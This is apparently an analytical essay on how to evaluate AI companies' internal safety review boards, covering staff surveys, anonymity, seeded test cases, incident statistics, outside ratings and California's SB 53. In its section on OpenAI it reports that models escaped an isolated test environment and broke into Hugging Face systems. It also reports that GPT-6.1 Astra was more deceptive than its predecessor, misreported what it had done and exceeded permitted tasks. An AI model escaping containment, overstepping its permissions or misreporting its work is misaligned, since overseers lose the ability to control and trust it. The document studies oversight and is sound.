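Other events in the same months made staff more willing to speak. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about the dangers of AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that key staff who remained publicly endorsed his view. A New York Times article in The Irish Times, based partly on interviews with a dozen employees, reports that staff at several companies have met at private dinners and talked in encrypted chats, and that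 some have urged executives to pause development. One new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, says the best researchers can criticise their employers on social media partly because they are so hard to replace, though she cites dismissals at OpenAI as a sign that this protection has limits. A junior engineer in a product team has much less protection, so the people reporters quote may be poor guides to how safe other employees feel speaking out.

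Fear and organising can bias a survey's results in opposite directions. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, and half of them approve of its review board. If fear keeps most critics quiet, 30 of the 50 supporters might answer but only 15 of the 50 critics, so measured approval is 67%. Six months later, critics urge each other in a group chat to take part, and 45 of them answer, along with 30 supporters. Measured approval falls to 40%. Executives would think that opinion of the board had collapsed, though nobody had changed their mind. Counting all non-respondents first as critics and then as supporters gives bounds of 30% to 85% for the first survey and 30% to 55% for the second. Both ranges contain the true figure of 50%.

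People who do answer may also be rating something other than the board. Someone who believes the whole industry is moving too fast might give the board a 1 for everything, including how clearly it explains its conditions. Someone who expects to get rich when the company goes public might rate it generously, because bad results could leak. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to go public. An evaluator should record when each answer arrived and what was in the news at the time. The evaluator should also ask about specific reviews, because general anger or loyalty affects those answers less.

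### Why removing names does not protect a board of ten

Many surveys promise anonymity because they don't ask for names, but in a small group other answers can still identify someone. A person's position, team and year of joining may be enough if, for example, only one safety researcher on the infrastructure team joined in 2024.

Published averages can also identify people. Suppose a company reports that the board's ten members gave an average rating of 6.0, and that the nine who have served for more than a year gave an average of 6.22. The ten ratings add up to 60 and the nine add up to 56, so the rest of the board can work out that the newest member gave a 4.

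The usual way to protect respondents is to publish no result for a group below a minimum size, commonly five or ten. The minimum should apply to the number of people who answered, and to any group whose result a reader could work out by subtraction. Suppose 12 safety staff answer, nine from one team and three from another. A company with a minimum of five can't publish results for both the full 12 and the team of nine, because readers could then calculate the average for the other three.

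Reporting results only for groups above a minimum size doesn't protect anonymity when everyone in a group gives the same answer. If all 15 safety staff say that executives ignore their warnings, the executives know what each of them said. Written comments can also reveal who wrote them, because a manager may recognise a favourite phrase or an incident that only two people witnessed. Having an outsider summarise the comments is safer than publishing them word for word.

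With a board of ten, an evaluator has to give up either some detail or some anonymity. The report suggested in the previous section would reveal that one member rated the board 4. If one member has complained about the board all year, colleagues will assume the 4 was his, and he may suffer for it even if they are wrong. The company could combine the members' answers with those of safety staff, but that would hide any disagreement between the two groups. It is often better to have an outsider interview all ten members and report only points that at least three of them raised. The members should know this rule before they talk.

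### Who should hold the answers

The company should not keep the original answers, because whoever holds them can get around any rule about what to publish. Companies' existing channels for raising concerns illustrate the problem. In a January 2026 post about its policy, OpenAI (2026) describes an Integrity Line that employees can use anonymously at any hour, and says that it prohibits retaliation. Its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some issues may go to the audit committee of its board. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that the company's lawyers have a conflict of interest, because they would also have to defend it against the complaint. After September 2026, an employee might also be wary of the security team, because a security team examined the researchers' phones.

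A university or an independent research firm could collect the answers under a contract that gives the company only tables in which every group meets the minimum size. Because the company pays for the work, a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to please it. The contract should therefore let the firm publish its results without the company's approval, apart from a check for trade secrets.

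A court might also order whoever holds a staff survey about safety to hand it over. Such a survey is plainly relevant to a claim like the lawsuit described earlier, which criticises OpenAI's internal culture. California's attorney general served the company with an investigative subpoena before filing that lawsuit, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Company lawyers may prefer that no survey be run. Respondents are best protected if nobody records who gave which answer, because nobody can then disclose it.

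### Using a die to protect an answer

A method called randomised response protects people even from the people who read their answers. Suppose the question is "In the past year, have you kept a safety concern from the review board because you feared the consequences?" Each person privately rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a 1 must answer "yes", anyone who rolls a 6 must answer "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. A manager who sees a "yes" can't tell whether the person held back a concern or just rolled a 1.

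The evaluator can still estimate the true share. One sixth of people say "yes" because of the die, and four sixths tell the truth. If $\pi$ is the true share and $\lambda$ is the share of "yes" answers,

$$\lambda=\tfrac16+\tfrac46\,\pi \quad\text{so}\quad \pi=\frac{\lambda-\tfrac16}{\tfrac46}$$

If 40% answer "yes", the true share is about 35%.

The price is precision, since a third of the answers contain no information. The variance of the estimate is

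$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n\,(4/6)^2}=\frac{0.54}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of respondents. With honest answers to a direct question, it would be 0.35 × 0.65 / $n$, or about 0.23/$n$. Randomised response therefore needs about 2.4 times as many people for the same precision. With 100 respondents the margin of error is about 14 points either way, compared with 9 for a direct question. With the 18 submitters who answered our company's survey, it would be about 34 points, and for a board of ten the method is useless.

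The die also protects respondents only partially. If 35% of respondents have hidden a concern, a person who answers "yes" has a 73% chance of having done so, and a person who answers "no" has a 10% chance. That would be weak proof in a hearing, but a manager might act on suspicion alone. The answers should therefore still be anonymous, with the die as a second safeguard.

People also have to follow the instructions. Someone who has never hidden anything may refuse to say "yes" after rolling a 1, because it feels like a confession. If half of those who roll a 1 do this, the share of "yes" answers falls to about 32% and the estimate to about 22%. Respondents should use their own die at home, since they would wonder who else could see a virtual one on a work laptop. The method suits one or two questions that people would otherwise lie about, in a company with several hundred respondents.

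### Two surveys of AI workers

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is running a survey for any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. It covers concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. The core part takes about five minutes and an optional second part about ten. Coventry University's ethics board has approved the survey. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

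AIWI's safeguards are sensible. It urges people to use their own device and a private network. It doesn't record IP addresses, keeps contact details separate from answers, and makes every question optional, including which company a person works for. It also promises not to rank companies, so that nobody has a reason to make an employer look good or bad. Its promise of "no metadata collection" is confusing, because it says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to detect impostors. It may mean that it collects nothing that could identify a person, but a nervous employee would have to guess.

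This confusion arises because the less AIWI knows about respondents, the harder it is to exclude people who don't work at these companies. To screen them out, AIWI recruits through known routes, checks for odd answer patterns, and asks "trivial" questions about details that only insiders would know. These questions might keep out a prankster but not a former employee or a well-informed journalist. Staff who have just seen colleagues dismissed over sensitive information may also be reluctant to give even trivial inside details. AIWI also removes conflicting answers that suggest bad faith. It should set the rules for this before looking at the results, since honest people also contradict themselves.

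Recruitment is the larger weakness. Anyone eligible can volunteer, so AIWI has no fixed group of invitees and no response rate from which to calculate bounds. People with something to report are probably more likely to take part. AIWI is also an advocate. Its founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece that attacks OpenAI's handling of the three researchers. This may reassure the company's critics and put off its supporters. The results could show what kinds of barriers exist, but not what share of staff face them.

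A survey with the companies' cooperation could do better. An outside firm could give every employee a sealed envelope, picked at random from a box, with a single-use code inside. The firm would know how many people it had asked and that nobody had answered twice, but not who had which code. Cooperation is far from certain, though. Koch told Transformer that an AI company he didn't name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, from 2025, found that five of the six companies it examined had not published theirs.

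*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the second survey, by the marketing agency Movchan, in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed silent in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares in the company.

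The 82% figure covers people who kept quiet about any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, although the headlines refer to silence about safety. It would include someone who said nothing when a colleague exaggerated in a sales demonstration, and someone who raised nine safety concerns but withheld a tenth. The result is also not specific to review boards.

Readers also can't tell from the percentage who the respondents were. "AI workers" could mean researchers at frontier laboratories or people who add chatbots to shopping sites. If the agency invited 5,000 people and 200 answered, the share of all invitees who have kept quiet could be anywhere from 3% to 99%. Until readers can check the number of respondents, how the agency recruited them and who qualified, the survey shows only that some people who describe themselves as AI workers report having kept quiet for fear of harming their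 careers, which is a good reason to include the question in a better survey.

AIWI has published much more about its methods than its findings. The agency's finding, however, is much better known than how it was reached. Some academic work is similarly careless about samples. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. The median sample was a respectable 607 people, and 14 papers described their samples as representative, but they used the word inconsistently. In 38 of the 44, no participants had commented on the design.

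These were surveys of the public, so the figures don't show how companies survey their staff, but some of the warnings apply to staff surveys too. Tahaei and colleagues cite two British health surveys, run by different agencies, in which the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women was 1% in one and 6% in the other, with no such discrepancy in the majority group. Results can evidently depend on who asks, especially when people have less reason to trust them. Tahaei and colleagues also warn that questions can intimidate some groups into not taking part, and that weighting won't necessarily correct for this. If a safety team thinks a survey is a trap, asking a few of its members to criticise the draft survey might help more than weighting.

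### When the score becomes a target

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, gives examples of signs of a healthy risk culture. One is that anonymous surveys show that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so, and are familiar with the company's safety framework. Another is that staff use the internal reporting channels and the company acts on the reports.

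The indicator rewards favourable survey findings, so it gives companies a reason to run a survey, which many might not otherwise have, but also a reason to want a particular answer. A company can improve its score without making anyone safer or more comfortable. For example, it can run the survey the week after a pay rise, leave out contractors, or replace "Have you kept a concern to yourself?" with "Do you value openness?" A manager whose bonus depends on the score may also remind the team how important it is, which could pressure them to answer favourably.

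Survey scores can also rise when critics leave. Suppose 80 of 100 employees are comfortable raising concerns. If 15 of the other 20 resign, the figure rises to 94%, and the company can present this as progress in its risk culture. Employees in the insider-led workshop described earlier could at least see who would read their answers. In a survey meant for a regulator, staff may withhold honest complaints out of loyalty because they suspect the complaints will hurt their employer.

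Regulators could reduce these incentives by looking at how a company ran its survey and responded to the answers, and by giving no credit for a high score alone. An outside firm could choose the dates and keep the wording the same each year. The company would publish the response rate for each position, the number of "I don't know" answers, and how many people had left since the last survey. It shouldn't tie anyone's pay to the result. The company would have to explain a fall in the score but wouldn't automatically be penalized for it, because staff who have only recently learned that they can complain may well report many problems.

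## Checking opinions against decisions, incidents and outside assessments

If submitters say that a review board made them change their product, the product's version history should show the change. Evaluators can check many other opinions against the board's files in the same way. But people at the company also write those files, usually for some purpose other than evaluation, so the files can be misleading too.

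### Decision records

The list of cases a board reviewed leaves out launches that nobody submitted, so an evaluator needs a second list from a source the board doesn't control, such as the billing system or the log of software versions sent to customers. If the company released 46 products and updates last year and the board reviewed 40, she can ask about the other six, which may be trivial corrections. Both lists might still omit an agent that 5,000 customers use as a free "trial".

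A board that approved all 40 of its cases may simply approve whatever it is sent, or submitters may have learned what it objects to and fixed those faults beforehand or dropped projects that had no chance. The approval record would look the same in both cases, so the evaluator can compare teams' early drafts with what they submitted and look for messages that explain the changes. If an engineer wrote "we need a sandbox or the board will never pass this", that is good evidence of the board's influence, even if no member ever raised the matter.

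Counting the changes that a board required is usually more informative than counting refusals, although both the board and the product team can inflate the number. Board members can attach trivial conditions to every launch, such as changes to the wording of the manual, and a team can leave a few easy faults in its draft for the board to find. The only record that a team met a condition may be a box that the team itself ticked, so the evaluator should pick a few important conditions and test whether the product meets them. For example, if the board required a sandbox for a coding agent, the evaluator can tell the agent to open a file outside it.

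If no overrides are recorded, executives may respect the board's advice, or the board may never oppose anything they want, perhaps because they make their wishes known before the vote. If a draft recommendation changes from "postpone" on Monday to "approve with monitoring" on Thursday, the evaluator should ask who met whom in between. A long list of overrides is just as ambiguous, since the executives may be ignoring good advice or correcting an unreasonably cautious board.

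Even when a waiting time is calculated from recorded dates, it depends on whose delays are included. Adams, Kaewkungwal and colleagues (2014), in *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, assessed an ethics committee at a Thai university using its own records of 278 new studies over 45 months. The committee aimed to give final approval within 60 days of submission. That period includes the time researchers take to answer questions, so their slow replies can make the committee miss its target. An AI board should record every date on which a case changes hands.

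Written reasons let an outsider see which risks a board considered, but someone who writes them after the vote knows which decision they have to support. At the Thai committee, each member fills in a review form before the meeting, so an evaluator can compare what members noticed with what the committee told the researcher. At an AI company, this comparison might show that one member spotted the risk of deleted files and nobody mentioned it again.

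Adams and colleagues had three non-voting office employees extract the data and check one another's work. This was a sensible precaution, although their office was also the committee's secretariat. The outcomes they measured were approval rates, the ethical issues members raised and researchers' comments, none of which shows whether participants were safer.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a case that an evaluator prepares with known faults and gives to a review body to see which ones it finds. The best-known example is from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. In 2008 and early 2009, its investigators invented a medical device company that had only a mailbox. They then wrote a plan to test an imaginary device meant to help women heal after surgery.

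The device resembled several that federal guidance lists as posing a significant risk, and the plan was vague about important details. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) reports that the investigators sent the plan to three real commercial IRBs, which they had picked because their initial paperwork was less burdensome than other boards'.

One board voted unanimously to approve the study after asking for and receiving a consent form in simpler language. It recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". It had accepted the investigators' false claim that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device, although the agency's public database had no record of this. Another board asked for the results of animal tests mentioned in the plan. The third asked for a diagram of the incisions, and one of its members later called the plan the "riskiest thing I've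 ever seen on this board". The investigators couldn't answer such questions and withdrew the plan from both boards. None of the three boards questioned the imaginary researcher's forged CV and medical licence.

Coast IRB, the board that approved the plan, had done well by ordinary measures. The full board had considered the case, required a change and kept minutes, and a real applicant would probably have been delighted. The failure was visible only because the investigators knew what was wrong with the plan. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that soon after the test became public, Coast announced it would close.

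We can't estimate from this test how often IRBs approve dangerous studies, because the investigators chose boards with light paperwork. Even if they had picked three boards at random, one failure in three would be compatible with a true failure rate from 1% to 91%. Evaluators should also score each planted fault separately, since two boards judged the risk well but missed the forgery.

Most AI product teams are presumably more rushed than fraudulent, so a seeded case for an AI board should contain the mistakes that honest, rushed people make. For example, the summary of a coding agent's test results could show a pass on every test, while an appendix shows that the agent deleted files in two runs. Someone outside the board would prepare the file and make sure that no real launch depended on it. Members should know that a few such files will arrive during the year, but not which ones. Knowing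 this may make them more alert than usual, which would make the board look somewhat better than it is. Completely secret tests would avoid this, but members might stop trusting the evaluator.

The evaluator should include some files without serious faults, because a board that objects to everything will catch every planted fault. A board that objects to eight of ten faulty files can tell them from sound ones if it objects to only one of ten sound files, but hardly can if it objects to seven. Ten faulty files is still a small sample, and finding the fault in eight of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

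At a small company, members may know every major project and recognise an invented one. The evaluator could instead use a disguised old case or one from another company. No seeded case can test for a danger that nobody has thought of, which is a particular problem for frontier models.

Evaluators can compare boards by giving them the same case, which doesn't require planting a fault. Adams and colleagues cite a comparison of IRBs in Europe and the United States in which only 5 of 26 protocols won approval from every board. That figure depends on how many boards see each protocol, so it can be low even when each board is likely to approve. If eight boards each had an independent 80% chance of approving a protocol, all eight would approve it only 17% of the time.

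Disagreement doesn't show which board is right, and boards that agree may share a weakness, as the three boards that accepted the forged licence did. A company with only one board could split its members into two panels and have each review the same file. If one panel asks for another test and the other approves, comparing their notes should at least show what one of them overlooked or thought unimportant.

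### What the veterans' hospitals measured

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, some of whose IRBs Hall and colleagues surveyed, has audited its research in unusual detail. *Using Quality Indicators to Assess and Improve Human Research Protection Programs* (Tsan, Nguyen and Brooks, 2015) reports results from all 107 of the department's facilities that did research on people between 2010 and 2012. Auditors checked every consent form each year and every study at least once every three years. Each facility's auditors reported to its leaders and worked independently of its research department.

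Of the 18 quality indicators with data for all three years, nine improved significantly and none got significantly worse. The share of participants' records in which researchers had failed to obtain consent before starting fell from 2.2% to 0.35%, and the share of research staff without an approved description of their duties fell from 7.7% to 0.6%. But one indicator that depends directly on the IRBs' own work, the lapse rate for their regular re-reviews of studies, was 6.0% in 2010 and 6.1% in 2012.

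The fall in suspensions and terminations of studies for cause, from 2.8% to 1.5%, is ambiguous. Tsan and colleagues count it as an improvement but acknowledge that an IRB could achieve it by not suspending studies that it should suspend. They think such gaming is unlikely, because some indicators did not improve and site visits confirmed some of the improvements. The 2010 figure also included animal and laboratory safety studies, so the two years aren't fully comparable.

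Tsan and colleagues admit that the protection of research subjects "cannot be directly measured", and they leave open whether better indicators mean better protection. They counted serious, unexpected harms that were at least probably related to the research, and found 25 in 2010, 43 in 2011 and 17 in 2012, or about 12, 12 and 4 per thousand audited studies. They report no statistical test of that trend. The fall could reflect safer research, less dangerous studies or fewer reports. These indicators therefore can't show whether the people Hall and colleagues surveyed were right to rate their boards close to the ideal on protecting subjects.

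The indicators are more useful for finding where a programme is struggling. Nguyen, Brooks and Tsan (2014), in *Human Research Protection Programs at the Department of Veterans Affairs*, compared facilities by the size of their research programmes. Results differed significantly by size on 12 of 23 measures. Large programmes did best on none of those 12 and worst on six. In 2011, re-reviews lapsed in 3.2% of studies at facilities with small programmes and 8.6% at facilities with large ones. An AI company that doubles its launches without enlarging its review board might want to check whether more of its re-reviews are lapsing.

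### Why incidents are weak evidence

A company may point out that none of its last 30 releases caused a serious incident. If each release had the same independent chance $p$ of causing one, the chance of getting through 30 without any would be $(1-p)^{30}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{30}=0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p\approx 0.095$$

The clean record is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly one serious incident in ten releases. The company would need about 300 releases without an incident to rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence. By then, we could learn little about its current products from its early ones.

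Even a reliable rate wouldn't show what would have happened without the board. If review halved the rate from 10% to 5%, the company would need roughly 435 releases both before and after it set up the board to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Its models, customers and safety staff would also have changed between the two periods.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. If a careful company's products cause 10 incidents and it discovers eight, while a careless company's products cause 20 and it discovers two, the careless company looks four times as safe in the records. A board that improves monitoring may therefore see its incident count rise in its first year, and executives who judge it by that count would penalize it for the improvement. Near misses are more common than incidents and give an evaluator more to study, but records of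 them depend even more on people's willingness to report.

An evaluator can still learn a lot from a single incident by tracing how the decision was made. This means asking whether the board saw the case, what evidence it had, and whether anyone warned of the harm that later occurred.

### Two events at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, calls this a foreseeable governance failure caused by the company's own choices, including running the evaluation without certain safeguards. Branch presumes that those choices reached the chief executive, but this doesn't establish whether any review body approved them or even had the chance to.

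The Hugging Face incident involved models that were being tested, so a board that reviews only releases would have had no case to decide, and a survey of the people who submit cases to it would have missed the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses the models' behaviour and the safeguards on internal evaluations, and links to a technical report and to METR's investigation. An evaluator judging a review body would also need the original request to run the test, the names of those who approved it, and any objections and the replies to them.

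It isn't clear who was responsible for some of this work at the time. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the team that assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. Some important witnesses have also left. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October had been involved in investigating the attack.

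The company's response is better documented. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It did so after both the attack and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, so we can't tell how much either would have influenced these decisions alone. OpenAI also expects staff to pause a model's activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, which is too soon for a committee to meet. An evaluator who read only committee minutes would miss these pauses, so evaluators should also ask for the alert log.

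The other event was OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. OpenAI later cited it as an example of holding a model back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

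The decision shows that safety concerns can stop a launch at OpenAI, but not that a review body stopped this one. Rai's account attributes the explanation to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and doesn't mention a committee. Neither does Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which quotes Jain on the company's "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

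The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against the release and persuaded the executives. The safety team may have withdrawn the model before any formal review. The group's records would then contain no refusal, even if the team withdrew the model because it expected one. Or the executives may have decided that a release wasn't worth the trouble while public scrutiny was intense. Dated test results, draft recommendations and the executives' plans before they received advice could help an evaluator work out why the model wasn't released.

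She would also need to know what the "bar" was before the tests began. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the original report did not name the evaluations. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models.

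### What outside ratings measure

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts read the evidence and graded each company in six areas. Anthropic received a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. In governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so these grades can't reflect either of the OpenAI events.

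The index also draws on a 34-question survey for the companies, mostly about their whistleblowing policies and safety practices. Unlike the surveys described earlier, this one is addressed to companies rather than individuals. We can learn a company's whistleblowing policy from its official answers, but not whether engineers dare to use it.

The five companies that answered the questionnaire, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, are also the five highest-ranked. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Safer companies may be more open, or openness may give the reviewers more practices to credit. Taking part in the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so it counts directly toward a company's score. However, Z.ai scored 0.88, barely more than the 0.87 of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer.

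Readers have three reasons to examine the evidence behind a Future of Life Institute grade before relying on it. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether all seven experts gave a company a C or some gave it an A and others an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt.

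The specific findings are more useful than the grades for studying review bodies. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. An evaluator could ask staff about both points and request an example of what happened when a review body and the executives disagreed.

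*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses only safety frameworks, the policies companies publish for managing catastrophic risks. It scores 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best commitment from any company on each criterion would have scored 54%.

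Many of the frameworks say the company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, without making clear who has the final decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Unlike the index, this study gives the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so a company that thinks it was scored unfairly can identify exactly what it disputes.

The main limitation, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does. One company's board could meet every week, read all the test results and postpone several launches without the company's framework mentioning it, while another company could promise all of this and hold no meetings. The study also scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it controls a third of its risks.

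The two ratings aren't independent evidence either. Both rely on published documents, and the index's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as the four dimensions that Stelling and colleagues scored. A company may score low on both because the same passage is missing from its documents.

### What the law lets outsiders verify

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, makes some of these promises legally binding. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it requires major developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic harm, protect against it and respond to incidents. The law doesn't prescribe methods, but companies must follow the framework they publish and disclose any changes to it publicly.

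Members of the public can therefore check what the framework promises and whether its wording has become weaker, and can sometimes compare it with the company's visible behaviour. They can't read the review body's minutes or learn whether its members saw the full test results. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company has promised only to "consider" a pause, it would be hard to show that it broke that promise.

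Outside assessments differ on how much the government can verify. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy brief, argues that the law offers no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They say the law leaves companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, but gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

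Both can be right, since having the power to verify does not mean inspecting routinely. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs stronger ways to assess companies and to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also report that the law has inspired similar ones in Illinois and New York. Someone evaluating a company in Illinois can expect a similar mixture of corporate disclosure and government checks, but would need to read that state's law to know whether it gives anyone access to a review body's files.

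Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have to give their frameworks to the AI Office, which can check them against the Code's criteria. The public may see less than the office does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and international rules, found that these rules often let companies redact the safety protocols they publish.

An auditor with access to internal documents could check much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that audits should examine how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave. It found that, as of January 2026, even the best outside assessments lacked features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. The auditors who were promised in the White House accord could fill part of this gap if their contracts let them read case files and choose which cases to examine.

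### Combining evidence that conflicts

It is better to ask how likely a survey score, a refusal rate and a detection rate would each be under the competing explanations than to average them into a meaningless number. Suppose a careful board would find 80% of planted faults and a rubber stamp would find 20%. Finding three of ten planted faults is then 256 times as likely for a rubber stamp as for a careful board. Forty approvals in a row are much weaker evidence, because a careful board might also approve everything if submitters fix faults in advance.

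An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Write down each claim about the board, such as "members see the evidence they need", and decide beforehand what would count against it.
2. Compile a list of launches without the board's help, and find out why any of them are missing from its records.
3. Choose a random sample of cases, including approvals that nobody disputed, and add all the major launches. Read the files and test whether the products meet the board's conditions.
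4. Ask people in at least two positions what happened in those cases before showing them what the files say.
5. Give the board several seeded cases, mixed with sound ones.
6. When two sources conflict, check that they concern the same case and period. Then look for evidence that neither side controls, such as version histories or the date on a test result.
7. Report a separate finding for each claim, and say which conflicts remain unresolved.

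Suppose a company's review board approved all 40 of its cases last year. Submitters rate its thoroughness 6 out of 7, while safety staff rate it 3. The case files show that members asked sensible questions and that teams met most of the board's conditions. But when the board is tested with ten planted faults, it finds only three.

The evaluator finds that all seven faults the board missed were in the appendices to the test results, while the company normally sends members a four-page summary. When she asks about thoroughness again, she learns that submitters and safety staff had been rating different parts of the review. Submitters describe the good questions asked at the meeting, while safety staff describe results that never reached it.

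The evaluator then gives the board seven new files with similar faults, this time with the complete test results. If the board finds six of them, its members are probably competent and the company should change what it sends the board. If the board still finds only one or two, the members may need more time, more technical knowledge or new colleagues, and the evaluator would have to find out which.
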